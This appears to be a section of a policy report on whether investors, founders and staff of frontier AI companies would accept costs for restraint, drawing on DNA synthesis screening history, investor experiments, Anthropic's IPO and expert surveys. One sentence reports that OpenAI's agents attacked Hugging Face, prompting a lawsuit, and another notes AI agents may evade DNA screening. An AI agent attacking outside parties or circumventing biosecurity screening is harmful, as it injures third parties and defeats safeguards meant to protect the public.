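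Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on a common screening method. It now has 36 members with about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026). These companies compete directly, so the consortium is a better parallel to frontier AI than INPO. Their motives were partly selfish. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) notes that the industry began to act partly to ensure that any government requirements would be sensible.

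Screening has become a heavier burden on suppliers as DNA has become cheaper. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (2017) explains that the cost of screening stays roughly constant, mostly because trained people have to examine ambiguous orders. Suppose screening costs $5 per order. If the price falls from $500 to $50, screening rises from 1% of the price to 10%, and a supplier that skips it can offer a noticeable discount. Jason Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers that don't screen may win the order.

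Buyers cannot easily tell which suppliers screen well. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) points out that there is no agreed way to verify a supplier's claims. For *Screening State of Play* (2024), researchers contacted 56 suppliers and other organisations about screening, but only 18 gave full answers, and 14 of those belonged to the consortium. The least careful suppliers are probably also the least likely to answer.

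Because of these gaps, screening 80% of the market does not necessarily provide 80% of the protection. Screening will catch someone who orders a dangerous sequence carelessly, but a determined attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, perhaps abroad. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. A careful AI developer has the same problem when a criminal it refuses can download a similar model for free.

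The suppliers have therefore asked for binding rules, and by December 2026 they had got part of what they wanted. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out its terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.
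- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report suspicious orders.
- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.
- A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

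The policy does not cover buyers without federal money. They carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January would close this gap by directing the Commerce Department to require screening by all suppliers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

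The rules may also arrive late. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcome the policy but warn that scientists can now assemble whole genomes from very short pieces of DNA, and that AI agents may get around many current screening methods. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA screening and wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It says it would move on to other safeguards if screening stopped working.

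The history suggests that AI developers might maintain modest restraint for years without a law, as long as each gives up little by doing so. It also shows that a government can reward restraint by buying only from companies that meet a standard, without banning anything. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used the same buying power to remove safeguards.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June that called for compulsory DNA synthesis screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Screening is sensible policy, but the letter is weak evidence that they would hold back their own systems, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

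### Where restraint lasted

| | Who controlled the asset | What they held back | What made restraint pay, or not | What government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | Managers of DuPont, a listed company | Nothing | It did not pay, because penalties were distant and looked unlikely | Relied on companies to report their own risks, then fined DuPont |
| Nuclear plants | Electric utilities | Unsafe operation | Fear of a general shutdown, insurance and shared liability | Could close plants, and made operators share the cost of accidents |
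| Starlink | Elon Musk | Coverage near Crimea and, reportedly, around Kherson | It cost little revenue, and Ukraine had no alternative | Bought control over part of the service |
| Synthetic DNA | Competing companies | Suspicious orders | Low cost per order and a wish to shape future rules | Issued voluntary guidance, then set conditions on federal money |

Famous cases are a poor sample of how owners behave. Lawsuits made DuPont's documents public, but a chemical company that quietly bought an incinerator in 1984 would have left no such record. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because theory made it one of the least likely companies to pollute. It is therefore a good test of whether wealth and reputation are enough to prevent pollution, but it does not show how often they fail. INPO became a model for other industries because it seemed to work, and people wrote less about schemes that collapsed.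 Readers would conclude that guardians of a mission usually lose to owners if they studied Ben & Jerry's instead of Starlink, and they would think better of industry pledges if they never read about Responsible Care. The cases also differ in so many ways that each can illustrate a mechanism but cannot prove that it decided the outcome.

Among these cases, restraint lasted longest at the nuclear plants and the DNA suppliers. In both industries, one company's failure could quickly bring public anger or strict rules on all the others, and restraint cost each company little. Chemical companies faced the same risk after Bhopal, but under Responsible Care nobody inspected them or punished them for breaking their promises. In the nuclear industry, INPO could inspect plants and punish violations, with help from insurers and the regulator. The DNA suppliers want a law because they cannot yet reliably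 inspect or punish one another.

Frontier developers also share this exposure and have begun to admit inspectors, but no insurer or regulator routinely acts on the inspectors' findings. Holding back at little cost is the hardest condition for them to meet, because a developer that delays its best model may lose its customers. A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order loses one sale, and a utility that closed a reactor for repairs in 1980 kept its customers.

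## Experiments, surveys and markets: what investors, founders and staff will give up

A company's willingness to lose customers by holding back its systems depends partly on whether its investors, founders and staff would accept less money in exchange for less harm. The theory of owners who care about outsiders assumes that some would. Economists have tested this by having people choose between their own profit and the good of others, often with real money.

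### Bidding for generous and harmful companies

*The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which 1,047 people signed up online between 2019 and 2023. The 832 who passed a quiz on the rules bid for a share in each of three invented companies. One company gave 10 to 50 cents of its profit to a charity, another took 10 to 50 cents from the charity and paid it to the shareholder, and the third did neither. A random draw then set the price, and participants bought the share if they had bid more than that, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the share was worth to them.

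Participants bid 37 cents more for each extra dollar that went to charity. They were not fully attentive, since an extra dollar for themselves raised their bids by only 61 cents. After correcting for this, Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that participants valued a dollar for charity as much as 61 cents for themselves. Doubling the gift roughly doubled the extra amount they bid. Making all the sums five times larger did not change the result.

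In the basic version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share, so a higher bid did no good. In another version, the money moved only if the participant bought. Bidders motivated by consequences should pay extra only in the second version. The premium was 37 cents per dollar in the first and 55 cents in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that investors want to own companies that match their values, and find no evidence that they want to change what companies do. A larger experiment might find some interest in consequences, but these bidders paid extra even when buying made no difference to the charity.

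In the Hart and Zingales model, ordinary investors pay full price for a harmful company if they had no part in its decisions. These bidders paid less for such companies anyway, so a careful developer might get a slightly higher share price. Investors like these should also be less persuaded by the argument that a rival will release a dangerous model if their own company does not, because they dislike owning the company that releases it. But they can avoid that by selling their shares to someone with fewer scruples, which does not make the model any safer.

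### Paying the same for ten times the benefit

Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, ran a similar test with experienced investors. They recruited 527 members of a Dutch investors' association and 125 wealthy impact investors, who invest partly to do good. Participants chose between two funds with the same risk and past returns, one of which also cut carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers raised that fund's fee until the participant switched, to measure how much each would pay for the cut. They then invested €1,000 for each of ten randomly drawn participants, following that person's choices.

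Some participants saw a fund that saved half a ton of carbon dioxide, and others saw one that saved five tons. The table shows the average extra fee on a €1,000 investment.

| Who chose, and what differed | Smaller benefit | Benefit ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors: 0.5 or 5 tons saved | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Impact investors: 0.5 or 5 tons saved | €48.38 | €49.64 |
| Private investors who saw both funds: 0.5 and 5 tons | €31.09 | €40.07 |
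| Private investors who saw both funds: 0.05 and 0.5 tons | €28.01 | €36.89 |
| Private investors: past return higher by 0.5 or 5 percentage points | €12.82 | €121.22 |

Investors paid nearly ten times as much for ten times the extra return, but hardly any more for ten times the environmental benefit. Afterwards, 95% could recall the exact tonnage, so they had not overlooked the figures. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest increase in what investors would pay for the larger benefit, but it does rule out a nearly proportional increase. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the published version (2023).

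The contrast with the charity auctions probably comes from the units. A participant can compare a dollar for charity directly with a dollar for herself, but she can't do the same with tons of carbon dioxide. Harm from AI is even harder to compare with money because it comes as a small probability that experts dispute, so the Dutch result is likely the better guide.

Investors also misjudge how much good their money does. *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) reports that the median retail investor thinks putting €10,000 into a green fund offsets 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert says 2%, and the experts' most common answer is zero. Shareholders are unlikely to do better at judging what a two-week halt in training achieves.

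### Leaving a company that stays in Russia

In *Private sanctions*, Hart, Thesmar and Zingales (2024) surveyed 2,915 Americans in May and June 2022. They asked respondents to imagine being a shareholder, customer or employee of a company that refused to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and to say whether they would sell their shares, buy elsewhere or change jobs. If it cost them nothing, 66% said they would. That figure fell to 53% at a cost of $100 and 43% at $500. Hart and colleagues estimate from these answers that the average person would give up about $250 to cut ties with the company, even when doing so would not affect it.

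The survey varied how much leaving would hurt the company, but not the size of the harm to Ukraine. Shareholders were more willing to sell if the sale would push the share price down, while customers and employees showed no clear response to how much their leaving would hurt the company. Overall, shareholders were less willing to leave than the other two groups.

All of these costs were hypothetical. When the survey offered respondents a chance to give 50 cents of their $3 payment to Ukrainian relief, only 18% did. Donating is different from boycotting, and the main results held when the analysis left out people who said they would leave but did not donate. Still, many more respondents said they would give up $500 than donated 50 cents.

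Hart and colleagues argue that customers have the most power over companies because there are so many of them. A petrol company could afford to pay one reluctant employee $500 to stay, but offsetting a $500 cost to each customer would mean cutting its price by about 76 cents a gallon. Frontier developers differ because they rely on a few scarce researchers and on large business customers. Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. A manager who chooses an AI supplier is spending her employer's money, so her conscience may affect her choice less than it would if she were buying petrol for herself.

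### A fixed payment for a disaster of any size

Psychologists use the term "scope insensitivity" for indifference to the size of a benefit. It does little damage when the harms are small, but it could mean that investors' moral concerns do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The private investors in the main Dutch experiment paid an average of 4.6% of their investment for the greener fund. If the shareholders of a $1 trillion company gave up the same fraction for restraint, they would accept a loss of $46 billion, about 20 times the estimated cost of Anthropic's six-week delay. Investors like these would therefore easily tolerate delays like those seen so far.

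Suppose that a year-long pause costs the company $100 billion and lowers the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by two percentage points (all figures are invented). The pause saves shareholders an expected $20 billion of their own money, and they would give up another $46 billion for reasons of conscience. That leaves them $34 billion short, so they reject a pause that would prevent $1 trillion of expected harm. They would still be $34 billion short if the disaster were ten times worse. An owner who valued a stranger's dollar at five cents would also reject the pause for the smaller disaster, but would accept it for the larger one because her concern grows with the harm.

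Insensitivity to size also gives companies a reason to choose the cheapest form of restraint. If a two-week halt earns as much goodwill as a year-long one, a company that wants goodwill will stop for two weeks. Heeb and colleagues warn of the same problem in green finance, where firms can profit by selling a pleasant feeling instead of a real reduction in emissions.

Letting investors compare companies helps only a little. Investors who saw both green funds paid about 30% more for the better one, but what they paid for each barely changed when both funds did a tenth as much good. If AI developers were ranked by safety, investors might therefore reward the most careful company even if none was careful enough.

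These figures may not carry over to AI shareholders. The participants were spending the researchers' money, and the benefit was certain. None of the three experiments offered a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that could also kill the investor. Such an offer might make people more sensitive to the size of the benefit.

### What buyers paid for Anthropic

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 risked real money on a company that had warned them its mission might reduce their returns. Their shares carry a minority of the votes and, the Los Angeles Times reports, will pay no dividends in the foreseeable future. The prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to society" from advanced AI.

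Demand was strong anyway. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 after setting a range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Buyers evidently accept the trust, the founders' control and the warnings at that price.

The price does not show that buyers accepted the structure without a discount. If the same company would have sold at $100 without a trust or a founders' share, buyers demanded a 17% discount for the structure, even though $83 was above the range. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without it. The range was also lower than buyers' earlier estimates of fair value, which The Paypers (2026) reports were up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and later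 $1.2–1.3 trillion as technology shares fell.

Some buyers had no view on governance. Index funds have to buy any stock that joins their index, and Khaleej Times cites an estimate that they will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Other buyers may simply have feared missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

The price also does not show that shareholders would accept a costly pause. At the opening-bell ceremony, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are ...". One investor might buy because she would accept lower returns for such a pause, and another because she expects competition to prevent it, and both would bid the same. The prospectus warned about less careful rivals, which gave investors reason to expect that competition would prevent a pause.

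### Share prices after delays and incidents

A listed company's share price could show what investors think of a delay, but the known delays are too small to show up clearly. The estimated $2.3 billion cost of Anthropic's six-week delay is about 17 cents a share, while on the first day of trading the price fell nearly $18 from its high to its close. Press reports after the announcement still valued the company at roughly $1.3 trillion, about the same as at the first day's close, so investors did not panic, but such rounded figures could hide a fall of a few percent. OpenAI's pauses can't be studied this way because its shares are not listed.

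Incidents can cost owners money. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after its chatbot, Bard, got a fact wrong in an advertisement. Investors may have been punishing the company for rushing, but they may equally have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which would be a reason to hurry. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and WGCU reports that California sued the company over the attack in November. Owners who want to sell shares to the public therefore have some reason to avoid a scandal before they do.

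The market reaction to the midterm elections is more informative about restraint that the law might impose. WGCU reported that technology shares fell as investors anticipated a crackdown by the new Congress. After the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November, buyers cut their estimates of Anthropic's value by about $200 billion. Worries about debt and data centres surely explain part of this. But if investors had expected binding rules to work like a profitable cartel, the prospect of such rules should have raised the value of the leading developers.

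### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. At the offer price, that share is worth about $120 billion, and they would keep roughly $30 billion. How much the pledge changes their incentives depends on when they must give, to whom, and whether anyone can enforce it. The Straits Times, which reported the pledge from a draft of the prospectus, does not mention any of these terms.

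One rule could encourage the founders to delay their donations. A founder who has "sold too many shares" can lose his place in the company that holds the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If gifts count as sales, a founder who gave his shares away early might lose his vote. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion, and it is unclear whether any of that money will go to charity.

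The pledge is evidence that the founders would give up money, but weaker evidence that they would pause. Founders can give away shares without their company losing its lead over rivals. A founder who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in front could give away his whole fortune and still refuse to stop training. He would care most about the influence he would lose in a pause, and the pledge does not show that he would give that up.

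### What employees say, sign and pay for

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies asking the American government to prepare for a possible slowdown, had more than 1,100 signatures at its launch in July 2026. Signing was easy, especially alongside so many colleagues, and nobody had to give up pay or promise to resign. But many employees own shares in their companies. Someone with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000 if a slowdown cut its value by 10%, so signing the letter is better evidence than telling a pollster that safety matters.

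Like the executives' promises, the letter is about companies slowing down together, so an employee could sign it and still oppose a pause by her company alone. The signers made no threat, unlike the OpenAI staff who wrote in November 2023 that they would leave unless Altman returned.

Clear cases of employees giving up money for their views are rare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. People like Kokotajlo tend to leave, which may make the remaining staff less inclined to object. No public survey appears to have measured how much pay employees of frontier developers would give up for slower development.

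### Whom experts hold responsible

Outside experts have answered the related question of who ought to act. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their views. The experts rated 24 risks for the next five years.

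The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) most responsible for dealing with the risks. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned because those who can prevent the harm would not suffer most of it. This matches the economists' account of externalities, but the study measured opinions about responsibility, not how companies behave. Its definition of responsibility also combines the ability to act with a duty to act, so a high rating for developers does not mean that the experts blamed them.

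The experts rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the joint most severe risks. Competitive dynamics here means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that, if nothing changed, such competition would cause a catastrophe within five years. Catastrophes included events that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the estimate covers events far smaller than the $50 trillion disaster in the earlier examples. These results are averages of personal judgements, and nobody can yet check them against a record of similar events.

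With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for only five of the 24 risks, and competitive dynamics was not among them. They apparently think that realistic measures could make the race much less dangerous, but they were not judging how much money owners would give up to adopt them.
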